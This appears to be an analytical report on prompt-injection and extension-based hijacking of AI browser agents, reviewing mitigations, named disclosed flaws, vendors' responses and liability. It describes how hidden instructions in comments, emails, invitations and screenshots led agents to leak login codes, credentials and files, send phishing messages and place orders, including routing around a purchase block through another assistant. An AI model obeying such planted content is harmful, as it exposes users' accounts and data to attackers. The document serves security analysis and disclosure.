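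Logged-out mode, which OpenAI offered in Atlas, is the strongest and simplest of these limits. An agent without the user's logins cannot send mail from the user's account, whatever instructions a page contains. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* recommends the mode for work such as holiday research. The mode is useless for sorting an inbox, and it doesn't protect anything the user typed into the request. In the Washington tests, the logged-in setting stayed on once chosen, so a user who needed it for one task could easily leave it on for the next. Users of the ChatGPT desktop app can get much the same protection by not signing in to anything in its built-in browser.

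Confirmation prompts often depend on two judgements, so they are weaker limits than they look. First, the system must recognise that an action is important enough to ask about. Code can do this for a fixed list of sites, but for other consequential actions Parker says only that Chrome's agent "will try to pause". Iqbal cites a test in which Comet, sent to a fake Walmart shop, sometimes entered the user's saved card details and completed the purchase without asking. Second, the user must judge the request correctly. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point to years of research showing that people don't reliably notice or act on warnings, and that frequent prompts make them less careful.

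Asking the user less often may help. In Iqbal's tests, asking only about third-party elements would have interrupted 112 of 1,091 ordinary tasks, and about half of those interruptions were for cookie notices and similar dialogs.

The table separates what code can enforce in each measure from what someone or something still has to judge.

| Measure | Enforced by code | Left to judgement | Who must cooperate |
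|---|---|---|---|
| SOPGuard | A pause when labels differ from the receiving site | Which sources a text draws on, and whether to approve | Harness maker, user |
| CELLMATE | Which web requests go through | Which rules the task needs | Every website involved, browser or extension maker, user |
| Chrome's site lists | Which sites the agent can use | Which sites are relevant | Google |
| Site permissions | Which sites the agent can use | Which sites to trust | Harness maker, user |
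| Logged-out mode | No access to accounts | Whether the task needs a login | Harness maker, user |
| Confirmation prompts | A pause before listed actions | Which other actions matter, and whether to approve | Harness maker, user |

None of these measures requires access to the model's weights, so Perplexity could build most of them into Comet. Google's advantage here comes from owning both the browser and the harness, and owning Gemini adds little.

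### Tasks that resist limits

Some tasks require the very action that a limit would block. Moving data between two sites at the user's request is the clearest case.

Suppose a user asks the agent to copy a delivery address from an online shop into a form on another site. The agent must be able to read the shop's account page and type into the form. The form's owner has added an injection that instructs the agent to enter the user's order history as well. Both sites are on the approved list, and typing into the form is a permitted action. SOPGuard would detect data moving from the shop to the form and ask the user to approve the transfer. Wang and colleagues describe an approval prompt that names the two sites, so the user, who has just requested a transfer between them, would see nothing unexpected and would probably click "Approve".

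The honest and hostile transfers differ only in which data moves, and that depends on what the user meant. A prompt showing the exact text would help users who read it. OpenAI's Safe Url sometimes does this, but only for transfers it detects. A stricter harness could let the user select the address and then copy only that field, without involving the model. That would be a hard limit, but it would leave most of the work to the user.

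Replying to email is difficult for a similar reason. A harness could let the agent email only people already in the conversation, which would stop it from forwarding tax documents to a stranger. But if the attacker wrote the email that the agent is answering, the attacker is a permitted recipient, and the reply can contain the private information.

An agent's choice between products is even harder to limit, because the harmful action and the correct one can take the same form. An agent that is misled by a fake safety warning and books the wrong hotel has used only permitted sites and requests. A spending cap at least limits the loss to a known sum, but there is no equivalent cap for leaks of private information, because a single permitted message can contain a whole medical history.

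## Which faults came from parts the firm did not own or did not check?

A limit written in code protects users only if the code works. On 26 December 2025 the security firm Koi Security told Anthropic that any website could give Claude in Chrome instructions as if the user had typed them, without the user clicking or approving anything. In Koi's demonstration, one visit to a hostile page gave the attacker lasting access to the user's Gmail, Google Drive and contacts. The fault was in the harness, which passed on the attacker's words as the user's own, so the attacker did not have to trick the model into mistaking a web page for its user.

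### A supplier's CAPTCHA on Anthropic's domain

The attack, which Koi called ShadowPrompt, combined faults in two firms' software. Anthropic's extension could receive messages from web pages, and one type, meant for introducing new users to the product, sent its text straight to Claude. The extension accepted these messages from any site whose domain ended in .claude.ai.

One claude.ai subdomain hosted a CAPTCHA, a test to tell people from bots, that another company, Arkose Labs, supplied. Arkose had left an old version of one component online with a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an outsider run code inside someone else's page. An attacker's code running there had a claude.ai address, so the extension treated it as Anthropic's.

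Anthropic confirmed the report within a day and released a fix on 15 January 2026, 20 days after receiving it. The fix made the extension accept messages only from claude.ai itself. Koi checked that its attack no longer worked, and Anthropic closed the report on 27 January. Two days later Anthropic reopened it, because the flaw in Arkose's component still endangered people with older versions of the extension. Arkose received a report on 3 February, confirmed the flaw the next day and fixed it on 19 February.

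Anthropic could therefore protect everyone with an up-to-date extension without Arkose's help. It could presumably have protected users with older versions too by taking the subdomain offline, but that would have disabled its own CAPTCHA. According to Koi's timeline, Arkose heard about the flaw 39 days after Anthropic did, though Anthropic may have contacted its supplier privately before then. If it did not, the delay was a small gap in responsibility within a product that one firm supposedly controlled.

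Anthropic's published attack success rates also do not cover ShadowPrompt, because the attacker's order did not reach Claude as web content. A model that scored 0% on those tests could still obey a message forged to look like it came from the user. The action classifier that Anthropic later added to the extension might not have helped much either, since it would have treated the attacker's order as one of the user's messages. It might still have blocked an action that looked dangerous regardless of who asked for it.

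### Commands from other extensions

The January fix restricted which address could send commands to Claude, but not whose code could run at that address. Browsers let extensions change the pages a user visits, as ad blockers do, so a second extension can put its own script on claude.ai.

The security firm LayerX reported on 27 April 2026 that Claude in Chrome would follow instructions from such a script, a flaw it named ClaudeBleed, according to VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw lets malicious add-ons hijack AI actions*. CyberInsider reported that a malicious extension with no special permissions could use Claude to steal emails, open private GitHub repositories and take files from Google Drive. Anthropic replied that it already knew of the flaw and would fix it, according to CSO Online's *Claude in Chrome is taking orders from the wrong extensions* (2026).

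Version 1.0.70 of the Claude extension, released on 6 May, added permission prompts for sensitive actions. LayerX got around them within three hours by switching the extension to its "Act without asking" mode.

Anthropic also stopped scripts on claude.ai from sending Claude text of their own. After that, a script could only start one of nine tasks built into the extension. Three are practice exercises, three use DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar.

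On 21 May another firm, Manifold Security, reported that a rogue extension could still start those tasks. The Hacker News (2026) explains that Claude in Chrome did not check whether a click on its start button came from a person or a script. By default, Claude still asked for approval before reading anything, so a forged click started the task but did not complete it. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", the task ran without asking for approval. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the other.

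The nine-task limit was an improvement, because an attacker who can only start a fixed task can't just tell Claude to forward the user's mail. But the extension still could not reliably distinguish a user's request from a script's (Malwarebytes, *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*, 2026).

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic considers the matter closed. It acknowledged Manifold's report within a day, then closed it because the earlier ClaudeBleed report covered the same problem and, Anthropic said, "remains open pending a complete fix". Anthropic marked that earlier report as resolved before 9 June. Yet Manifold found the relevant code unchanged in version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, eight versions after the one it had first examined. The Hacker News unpacked the same version and confirmed this. There was no patch by 14 July, and Anthropic does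 not appear to have announced one since, so it is unclear whether later versions fixed the problem. Manifold says one line of code would fix it, because the browser already marks which clicks come from a real user.

Manifold reported a second weakness, which no attacker could exploit at the time. The extension's side panel read its permission mode from its own web address, so it could open in the mode that skips approvals. Anthropic replied that only the extension itself sets that address, for tasks the user has already chosen to run unattended. That answer is fair as long as no other bug lets an outsider set the address. Manifold would prefer that the panel always start in the mode that asks for approval.

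The software company Hexnode (2026) says that "Act without asking" has since become "Skip all approvals", and that this mode does not check actions automatically either. As of 16 July, Hexnode knew of no real attacks using Manifold's finding.

Browsers limit each extension to what the user has allowed, so an extension that can only change claude.ai should not be able to open anyone's Gmail. By commanding Claude, it gains the much broader access that the user gave to Anthropic. A malicious extension may already be able to read pages and act in the user's accounts without Claude's help, which is a good reason to rank these flaws below ShadowPrompt, which needed only a visit to a web page.

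### BragJack and the trusted page

In September 2026 the firm Forever Security showed that the problem affected other companies' assistants as well as Anthropic's. Its attack, BragJack, used one malicious extension to reach the assistants in Chrome, Comet, Edge and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome, according to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026). The extension needed two common permissions, one to change web pages and one to change the browser's network traffic.

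In all five products, the part of the assistant in the browser accepts commands from one trusted web page, such as perplexity.ai for Comet. Forever Security took over that page and sent commands through it.

What the attacker could do depended on what each company had allowed its assistant to do. In Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, the attacker could control the agent. In Comet, the attacker could also read files on the computer, take screenshots and see the browsing history. In Chrome, the attacker could not control the agent but could read files, take screenshots and turn on the camera and microphone. The panel in which Gemini runs had those powers, so the attack on Chrome did not depend on the model's output.

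The Chrome case was the oldest. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported it to Google on 23 October 2025, and Google released a fix in early January 2026. Chrome deliberately lets extensions change the Gemini website in an ordinary tab, where the site has no special privileges. When Chrome loaded the same website in its Gemini panel, it gave the site access to files and the camera but still let extensions change it. Google owned the website, the panel and the browser, and the fault was in how it had connected them.

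Microsoft fixed the flaw in Edge on 2 July 2026. Chrome's flaw has a severity rating of 8.8 and Edge's has 4.2. Both have a CVE number, a public identifier that customers can use to look up a flaw and the versions it affects. The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome have no CVE number, and Forever Security is the only source for them. Forever Security says it earned bounties for all five products, from $600 for Claude in Chrome to $7,000 each for Chrome and Comet. If so, the companies behind the three products without a CVE number also thought the findings were worth paying for.

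Some of the firms reporting these flaws have a commercial interest in them. Koi sells software that monitors extensions, and Palo Alto Networks sells a browser designed to stop attacks by extensions. They also demonstrated the attacks themselves, and The Hacker News describes BragJack as a research demonstration, not an attack criminals have used. Still, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all changed their products in response to such reports, which is better evidence that the flaws were real than the firms' marketing. Unit 42 adds that attackers sometimes buy or take over a legitimate extension and send its existing users a malicious update, so even careful users can end up with a malicious extension.

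### From the browser to the desktop

The trust placed in claude.ai can also spread to the firm's other products. Claude Dispatch was a feature for sending tasks from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on the user's computer. Weizman reports in *ThisBash Escape* (November 2026) that a malicious extension able to control claude.ai could use Dispatch to run code on that computer. The extension did not have to be on the same computer, so a compromised browser at home could expose a work laptop signed in to the same Claude account.

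Claude hesitated to install an unfamiliar software package but went ahead after Weizman's team, writing as the user, reassured it. The approval step also failed, because Dispatch's approval buttons were on the web page, where an attacker could use the extension to click them.

Weizman's team reported the flaw on 14 May. Anthropic accepted it as valid and said it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. According to Weizman, two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions, allow the same attack because they also let the website direct an agent on the user's machine. If that is right, retiring Dispatch will not by itself prevent the attack.

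### Where each fault lay

The table sorts the cases by the part that failed. It lists a malicious extension as the attacker's tool, because the extension did what its author intended. The entries for BragJack outside Chrome are inferences from the shared design.

| Case | Part at fault | Attacker's way in | Who could fix it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowPrompt | Anthropic's harness and Arkose's CAPTCHA | Any web page | Anthropic, for updated extensions; Arkose, for its component |
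| ClaudeBleed | Anthropic's harness | Another extension | Anthropic |
| Manifold's forged click | Anthropic's harness | Another extension | Anthropic |
| BragJack in Chrome | Google's browser, where it loads the Gemini panel | Another extension | Google |
| BragJack in Edge | Microsoft's browser or harness | Another extension | Microsoft |
| BragJack in Comet | Perplexity's browser or harness | Another extension | Perplexity |
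| BragJack in Opera Neon | Opera's browser or harness | Another extension | Opera |
| BragJack in Claude in Chrome | Anthropic's harness | Another extension | Probably Anthropic |
| Dispatch | Anthropic's link between its website and its desktop agent | Another extension | Anthropic |

None of the faults in the table came from the model. Manifold's forged click worked whichever Claude model the user had chosen. Perplexity and Opera, which rent most or all of their models, could probably fix their own products without asking a supplier.

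Anthropic could probably fix the fault in Claude in Chrome itself, although only Google could stop other extensions from changing claude.ai. Unit 42 notes that browsers already prevent one extension from commanding another. Anthropic's extension left a way around that barrier by accepting commands from a web page, which other extensions can change. If it accepted commands only from its own panel, the barrier would apply again, but users could no longer start tasks from the website.

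### Bugs that can be closed

These faults differ in kind from the model's tendency to follow instructions in what it reads. ShadowPrompt would work even against a model that always followed its user's instructions and never followed instructions from web pages, because the harness would present the attacker's order as the user's. An email telling the agent to forward tax documents would fail against that model.

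LayerX describes ClaudeBleed as a "confused deputy", a program with real authority that acts for the wrong person. David C describes language models in much the same way. But the harness, unlike the model, can get reliable evidence of who is making a request, because the browser can show which address a message came from and whether a person made a click.

An engineer can fix a bug in the harness and check that the fix works. Three days after Anthropic's January fix, Koi repeated its attack and the extension rejected it, but no comparable check exists for prompt injection.

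A fixable bug can remain open. After the January fix, researchers found three more ways to reach Claude through claude.ai in 2026, not counting Dispatch. The patches dealt first with the address and then with the text a script could send, but none confirmed that a person had made the request.

Some attacks belong to both categories. Trail of Bits compares its attacks on agentic browsers to cross-site scripting and similar web flaws, and blames inadequate isolation more than the model. In the PleaseFix attacks of August 2026, Zenity Labs took over five browser agents with ordinary content such as emails. These attacks also needed both a model that followed the content and a harness that let it act. A firm can fix the harness permanently, but attackers may still fool the model again.

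Integration removes the boundary between the model provider and the deployer, but none of the fixes in the table depended on that boundary. Anthropic still relied on a CAPTCHA supplier and a competitor's browser, and its users could have other extensions installed. Google depended on fewer outsiders, but it still failed to check how its own website and browser worked together. Integration can also add risks of this kind, since a firm with a website, an extension and a desktop agent has reason to let each accept commands from the others. Dispatch, for example, let an attacker move from a web page to another computer entirely through Anthropic's own products.

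## How did the firms respond when outsiders reported hijacking through web content?

On 27 January 2026 Anthropic closed two reports about its Claude in Chrome extension. One covered ShadowPrompt, which Koi Security had reported on 26 December and Anthropic had already fixed. Zenity had sent the other a day after Koi's, showing that a single email could hijack the extension. According to Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, Anthropic marked Zenity's report "informative", which generally means a report is useful but needs no immediate fix.

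Browser agent makers gave very different answers to reports of hijacking through web content, and even the same firm's answers varied. If integration creates one accountable party, such a report should get one clear answer. Four groups sent these reports to the makers of most of the well-known browser agents between July 2025 and August 2026: Brave, the security firms Zenity and LayerX, and the Washington researchers who had tested how agents handle the same-origin policy.

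### Brave's reports on Comet and Opera Neon

Brave found its first flaw in Comet while comparing it with an agent Brave was developing. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe an instruction hidden in a Reddit comment. When the user asked for a summary of the page, Comet collected the user's email address and a one-time login code from Gmail and posted both on Reddit. The attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account. Chaikin and Sahib blamed the harness, which gave the model part of the page without separating it from the user's request.

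Perplexity acknowledged the report within two days and released a fix. Brave tested the fix the next day and found it incomplete. On 13 August 2025 the flaw appeared to be gone, and Brave published its findings a week later. Brave then added a note that further tests showed Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack. Brave's verdict changed twice in a few weeks, as one would expect when the only evidence that a fix works is that a few attacks failed.

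On 1 October Brave reported that Comet also followed instructions written in screenshots in text too faint for a person to notice. Brave published the finding on 21 October with a timeline that lists no reply from Perplexity and no fix. The next day Perplexity's security team wrote that malicious prompt injection "remains an unsolved problem across the industry", according to PPC Land. That is true, but Comet users can't learn from it whether the screenshot attack still works.

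Opera responded poorly at first, then much better. On 14 October Brave reported that a web page could make Opera Neon leak the user's email address. Three days later Opera closed the report as "Not Applicable", which would have looked to an outsider like a denial of the problem. Opera later explained that its system had rejected the submission as a placeholder because it lacked written steps for reproducing the attack, and that its staff had not noticed. Staff found the report on 20 October in a routine check of rejected submissions and contacted Brave about five hours later. Brave checked that the fix worked before publishing, according to its *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*.

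Brave may also have influenced OpenAI's Atlas, a product it had not reported on. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a page on the personal website of Brave's Shivan Kaul Sahib, credits OpenAI with building several of Brave's recommendations into Atlas. Brave had recommended separating agentic browsing from ordinary browsing and asking the user before sensitive actions. Atlas's logged-out mode and its pauses on sensitive sites resemble that advice, though OpenAI may have developed them independently.

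### Local files and a password vault

PleaseFix is Zenity's name for attacks in which ordinary content, such as an email or calendar invitation, makes a browser agent act for the attacker. Zenity (2026) announced the first of them on 3 March, with Comet as the main example. In Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, a user asks Comet to accept a meeting, and the invitation leads the agent to open private files on the user's computer and send their contents to the attacker. Comet warned the user after sending the data in one version and gave no warning in another.

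Zenity reported the attack on 22 October 2025, the same day as Perplexity's statement about the unsolved problem. The model had followed the attacker's instructions, and the harness had let it open local files. A month later Bugcrowd, the platform that handled the report, raised it to P1, its highest severity. Perplexity could fix the harness without a better model, and on 23 January 2026 it released a hard limit that stopped the agent from opening local files.

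Four days later Zenity found another route to the same files. Perplexity blocked that too, and Zenity confirmed the fix on 13 February, 114 days after its report. But Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, published with the wider findings in August, describes a second way past the block. Zenity reported it to Perplexity but gives no date or outcome.

Both bypasses used unusual forms of a file's address that Perplexity's filter missed. This is limited evidence for Zenity's conclusion that an agent that follows untrusted instructions will almost always have another way to reach the same target, because it doesn't show that an agent with no access to local files could still reach them.

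The same kind of invitation could also make Comet take over the user's 1Password account if the user had left the password manager unlocked. The agent could change settings or extract passwords while showing the user nothing unusual, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities*. TechIntelPro reports that 1Password attributed the root cause to "Perplexity's model", not its own platform. Perplexity rents most of its language models, so 1Password probably meant the way Comet carries out tasks.

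### The purchase Atlas could not make

Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes two attacks on Atlas, which Zenity considered the most hardened browser agent it had tested. Both began with a comment under a post on X. In the first, a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread, and Atlas sent phishing messages to all the user's WhatsApp contacts. In the second, Atlas filled a shopping cart on Amazon and changed the delivery address to the attacker's.

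Four safeguards failed in the WhatsApp attack:

- a classifier that judged whether the page looked malicious
- a classifier that looked for prompt injections
- a check on whether the user really meant to act on a sensitive site
- an instruction to the model to ask before sending messages

All four depended on a model or a classifier judging correctly. Atlas also had a hard limit on Amazon, where its code would not let the agent click the final purchase button. Zenity's researchers spent a couple of days trying to get past this and failed. They then had the hijacked agent ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus placed it.

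OpenAI had blocked a click that placed an order, but Amazon had since let customers order through its shopping assistant, Rufus, as well. Any website can add another way to do something OpenAI has blocked, without telling OpenAI. Rules for web requests, such as CELLMATE's, would have the same problem here. A message asking Rufus to compare two tablets probably looks like the same kind of request as a message asking it to buy one, so the harness would have to block Rufus altogether or judge each message. Amazon is better placed to prevent unwanted orders, for example by making customers confirm Rufus's orders outside the chat.

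OpenAI could fairly reply that its limit worked, and Amazon could reply that Rufus did what a logged-in customer asked. This leaves a gap in responsibility between the agent's maker and the website's owner, regardless of who trained the agent's model. Zenity's timeline lists no report to Amazon.

Zenity reported both attacks to OpenAI on 11 January 2026. On 17 February OpenAI acknowledged "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments" and said it was actively working on resistance to such attacks. OpenAI did not issue a patch, and Zenity did not blame it, because Zenity saw no single line of code to fix. In August, days before OpenAI shut Atlas down, SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* still described the findings as unpatched.

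The report came weeks after OpenAI updated Atlas with a retrained model. Zenity doesn't specify which version it attacked, so its attacks may have worked on the updated version, or it may have developed them before the update.

### An inbox, and two missing replies

Zenity sent a test account an email that looked like an invitation to coffee. When the user asked Claude to summarize recent emails, the agent ran the attacker's code in the user's logged-in pages. This let Zenity copy the inbox, share every file in the user's Google Drive with the attacker, and take over accounts at Slack, X and Anthropic. The model had followed the instructions in the email, using the JavaScript tool available through the harness, which Roesner and Kohlbrenner later warned about.

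The attack also worked when Claude was set to ask before acting. Claude did not need approval for each site to run code, and the plan it showed the user before opening Google Drive looked reasonable.

On 12 January, Zenity sent Anthropic a second report, which described the account takeovers and contained stronger evidence of harm than the first. HackerOne, the platform that received the report, closed it the next day as a duplicate of the first. Anthropic later ruled it ineligible for its vulnerability disclosure programme.

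Zenity wrote in August that the risks "persist to this day", but gave no model, permission setting or number of attempts for that statement. By then Anthropic had added the classifier that checks Claude's actions, so the original attack may no longer work. An Anthropic help page also lists blocked categories of high-risk sites and confirmations for downloads. In Claude Code, the classifier never sees what the agent has read, but according to the page, it can see the latest screenshot in the browser. This makes it slightly weaker there, because an attacker may be able to put text in front of it.

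In August Zenity also presented attacks on Edge and on Gemini in Chrome. Both products try to keep the agent away from programs running on the user's computer, but Zenity got past both barriers. It gained control of the computer through Gemini and corrupted a database through Edge. In another set of attacks, Zenity planted false entries in the browsing history, which the agents later treated as facts about the user. Gemini deleted servers in the user's Amazon cloud account, and Edge leaked the browsing history.

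Zenity informed all five firms before publishing. Some issued fixes and others argued that the behaviour was intended, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*. Zenity gives much the same account, and neither account specifies which firm gave which response. Perplexity was evidently among those that issued fixes. Google and Microsoft do not appear to have made their replies public, so saying that either called the behaviour intended would be a guess. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* adds only that some firms declined to patch.

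Both companies do fix flaws of a more ordinary kind, as Google did after Unit 42 reported the fault in its Gemini panel.

### One attack on six products

LayerX tried one attack, BioShocking, on Atlas, Comet, Claude in Chrome and three smaller browsers, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. It built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers. When the user asked the agent to solve the puzzle, the agent came to treat everything that followed as part of a game. It then copied login credentials from the user's work GitHub account and gave them to the page. All six agents handed over the credentials, which were harmless test data.

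The models misjudged the situation, and the harnesses let them read from a logged-in account without asking the user. LayerX argues that asking at that point would have stopped the attack.

LayerX published its findings in June 2026, about eight months after its first report to a firm and five months after its last. It lists Atlas as "Fixed", Comet as "Closed / ignored" and Claude in Chrome as "Patch failed". The three smaller firms did not respond. Fellou had also received a report from Brave in August 2025, and Brave's timeline includes no reply.

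LayerX is the only source for these results. Mascellino (2026) asked the firms for comment, but *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* includes no answers. LayerX does not explain what OpenAI changed or how LayerX tested Anthropic's patch. "Fixed" might mean that Atlas had become better at recognising such manipulation, or only that it refused LayerX's puzzle, in which case an attacker could write a different one.

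### The Washington study

Roesner and Kohlbrenner sent their study to the makers of all seven products. Anthropic and Firefox did not respond, and Perplexity and OpenAI declined the report, according to the University of Washington. Roesner described "some really good exchanges" with people at Google, Microsoft and Brave. Microsoft had helped fund the work, which may have made that conversation easier.

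The report that OpenAI declined included a working proof of concept against Atlas. OpenAI acknowledged Zenity's attacks on Atlas, which went further, but again released no specific fix.

The table lists the reports by date.

| Reported | Product | What the agent did | Reply | Fix and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2025, by Chaikin and Sahib | Comet | Leaked a login code | Acknowledged within two days | Several fixes; still incomplete after 20 August |
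| 20 August 2025, by Brave | Fellou | Followed a page's instructions | None listed | None listed |
| 1 October 2025, by Brave | Comet | Followed hidden text in screenshots | None listed | None listed |
| 14 October 2025, by Brave | Opera Neon | Leaked an email address | Closed on 17 October, taken up on 20 October | Fixed; Brave confirmed it |
| 20 October 2025, by LayerX | Comet | Leaked credentials | Closed | None |
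| 22 October 2025, by Zenity Labs | Comet | Leaked local files | Acknowledged on 4 December | Fixed in January and February 2026; Zenity later bypassed it again |
| 30 October 2025, by LayerX | Atlas | Leaked credentials | Not published | Fixed, according to LayerX |
| 30 October 2025, by LayerX | Fellou, Genspark, Sigma | Leaked credentials | None | None known |
| 27 December 2025, by Zenity Labs | Claude in Chrome | Ran an attacker's code | "Informative", 27 January 2026 | No specific fix announced |
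| 11 January 2026, by Zenity Labs | Atlas | Sent phishing messages, ordered goods | Acknowledged on 17 February | No patch |
| 12 January 2026, by Zenity Labs | Claude in Chrome | Gave away accounts | Duplicate, then ineligible | No specific fix announced |
| 26 January 2026, by LayerX | Claude in Chrome | Leaked credentials | Attempted a fix | Failed, according to LayerX |
| Early 2026, by the University of Washington team | Seven products | In four, read across sites | Two silent, two declined, three in discussion | None announced |
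| Before August 2026, by Zenity | Comet, Gemini in Chrome, Edge | Reached programs on the user's computer | Not published by firm | Not published |

### What a closed report can mean

In these replies, the firms may be avoiding responsibility by calling the behaviour intended. Disclosure programmes deal with bugs that have a fix. If a firm treats prompt injection as outside its programme, the reporter may get no deadline, bounty or result, and customers get no public record. The firm could still act. Perplexity restricted Comet's access to local files, and Anthropic could presumably have restricted where Claude runs JavaScript. Zenity's account of the "informative" label includes no reason for leaving that tool unchanged.

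In *PleaseFix*, Zenity's co-founder Bargury (2026) calls the powers of these agents "design choices, not vulnerabilities", which is close to how the firms he criticises describe the behaviour. He means it as an accusation, because he thinks the firms have thrown away decades of browser security and rely mainly on training the model to behave. Both sides therefore agree that the agent works as designed, but they disagree about whether that excuses the firm. It is hard to see why it should, since a firm has more control over its design choices than over its accidental bugs.

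The other reading is that no single patch fixes this class of attack, and that firms respond by retraining their models and improving their classifiers. OpenAI took this approach from the start. Fortune reported that when users posted their first attacks on Atlas in October 2025, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, pointed to rapid response systems for blocking attack campaigns and continued work on the model. In Anthropic's own tests, newer models follow far fewer injections than the model that was current when Zenity filed its first report.

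Closing a report seems to prove little about whether a firm will address the problem. Opera closed a report and then fixed the flaw, and Anthropic closed Zenity's reports and later released models that were harder to hijack. Conversely, Brave and Zenity each confirmed a fix in Comet that later turned out to be incomplete.

The second reading explains the missing patches well, but not the lack of public retests. OpenAI and Anthropic both have Zenity's attacks on file. Either could run them against its current product and publish the result with a date and model name, without revealing how the attacks work. Neither appears to have done so. Without such results, outsiders can't tell whether a firm has quietly trained its model against a reported attack or ignored it.

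The reports also have weaknesses. Zenity announced a $125 million funding round in the week it presented PleaseFix, and its page on the attacks ends with an offer of a product demo. LayerX sells a browser security platform, and *New BioShocking attack manipulates AI browser into data theft* (Noa, 2026) advertises it beside the findings. Both companies' reports describe demonstrations on test accounts, not attacks by criminals.

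None of the reports gives an attack success rate. Zenity refined its Comet invitation on its own accounts, with no limit on attempts, until it worked reliably across many requests. A real attacker could do that too, although Zenity points out that so much practice gives the firm a chance to notice. Later models may resist all of these attacks as they stand, so a better test would let the attacker adapt them.

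### Did owning the model make a difference?

BioShocking is the closest to a fair comparison, because LayerX used one attack on every product. The two firms that tried to fix the fault, OpenAI and Anthropic, both train their own models. That makes sense, because a model that mistakes theft for a game needs better judgement, and retraining is one way to provide it. Perplexity could not retrain a rented model, but it could have made Comet ask before reading from a logged-in account. The three smaller firms may have had nobody to answer security reports.

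PleaseFix is evidence for the opposite conclusion. Perplexity made the clearest fix, and it needed no access to any model's weights to block local files. Opera, which also rents its model, repaired Neon within weeks. Anthropic has the most control over its model and publishes the most about that model's resistance to injection, yet none of its three entries from Zenity and LayerX ended in a fix that the reporter confirmed.

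Each firm's responses also varied too much to rank the firms by ownership. Perplexity treated one report as critical and closed another that had arrived two days earlier. OpenAI fixed one attack, acknowledged two and declined the Washington study. The type of fault may explain the responses better than ownership does. Anthropic fixed ShadowPrompt in 20 days, and Perplexity eventually blocked access to local files, because engineers could identify something specific for code to block in both cases. Reports that an agent had trusted the wrong person mostly got an acknowledgement, a closed ticket or no response.

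This sample is too small to conclude that integrated and partly integrated firms responded differently. Four groups filed all the reports, and they chose which products to attack and which of the firms' responses to publish. Firms may also have fixed other flaws without any public report.

Although Comet used models from other firms, Brave, Zenity and LayerX all knew to report its flaws to Perplexity, the deployer. None of them mentioned OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in their timelines as a supplier of Comet's models. If Perplexity asked any of those suppliers to make a model more resistant after these reports, neither side appears to have announced it.

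## Who bears the loss under contract and law?

Researchers report a browser agent's flaws to the firm that can fix them, but someone else often bears the loss from a successful attack. According to *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Anthropic's help page for the extension, users are responsible for every browser action Claude performs "on your behalf", including messages, purchases and changes to data. That wording leaves room for a user whose agent forwarded tax documents to an attacker to argue that Claude was by then acting on the attacker's behalf. The user could only make that argument after the disclosure.

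### What users agree to and what firms advise

Users often can do little to prevent the loss. By default, Claude's side panel asks for approval only when its screening flags a risk, so users who keep that setting are responsible for actions they weren't asked to approve.

The firms' contracts also leave much of the risk with the user. In 2025 OpenAI's standard terms for customers outside Europe offered its services "as is" and capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's consumer terms that year also had a $100 minimum but counted only six months of payments. For someone who has paid $20 a month for a year, the caps are $240 and $120. A single fraudulent transfer could cost far more. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such caps, especially against consumers, but a user would have to go to court to find out.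 The caps apply whether the model or the harness failed, so they give the user no extra protection when one firm provides both.

In their safety advice, the firms also leave many precautions to the user. In December 2025 OpenAI advised Atlas users to limit the agent's access to logged-in sites, check each confirmation request, and avoid broad instructions such as telling it to take whatever action their email needs.

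Anthropic goes further and suggests a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. It also recommends avoiding sites with content from unknown users, and strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome for financial accounts, legal documents, medical information or work accounts that contain sensitive company data. The advice is sensible, but a user who followed all of it could hardly let the agent use an email inbox, because strangers can write to it and most inboxes contain something on that list.

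Anthropic also leaves some of the risk with organisations. The extension is off by default for those handling patient data under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. An administrator can turn it on, but the agreement in which Anthropic accepts duties for such data does not cover it. A hospital that let its staff use the extension on patient records would therefore lack that protection.

The bank that issued the card may absorb the loss from an unwanted purchase. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50. It is less clear whether a charge counts as unauthorised when the cardholder gave the agent access to the account and an attacker misused that access.

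### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Websites can object to a browser agent even when it does what its user wants. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store. Perplexity released Comet anyway and declined to make it identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

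On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued. It found that Amazon was likely to win because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The appeals court threw out the order on 4 August.

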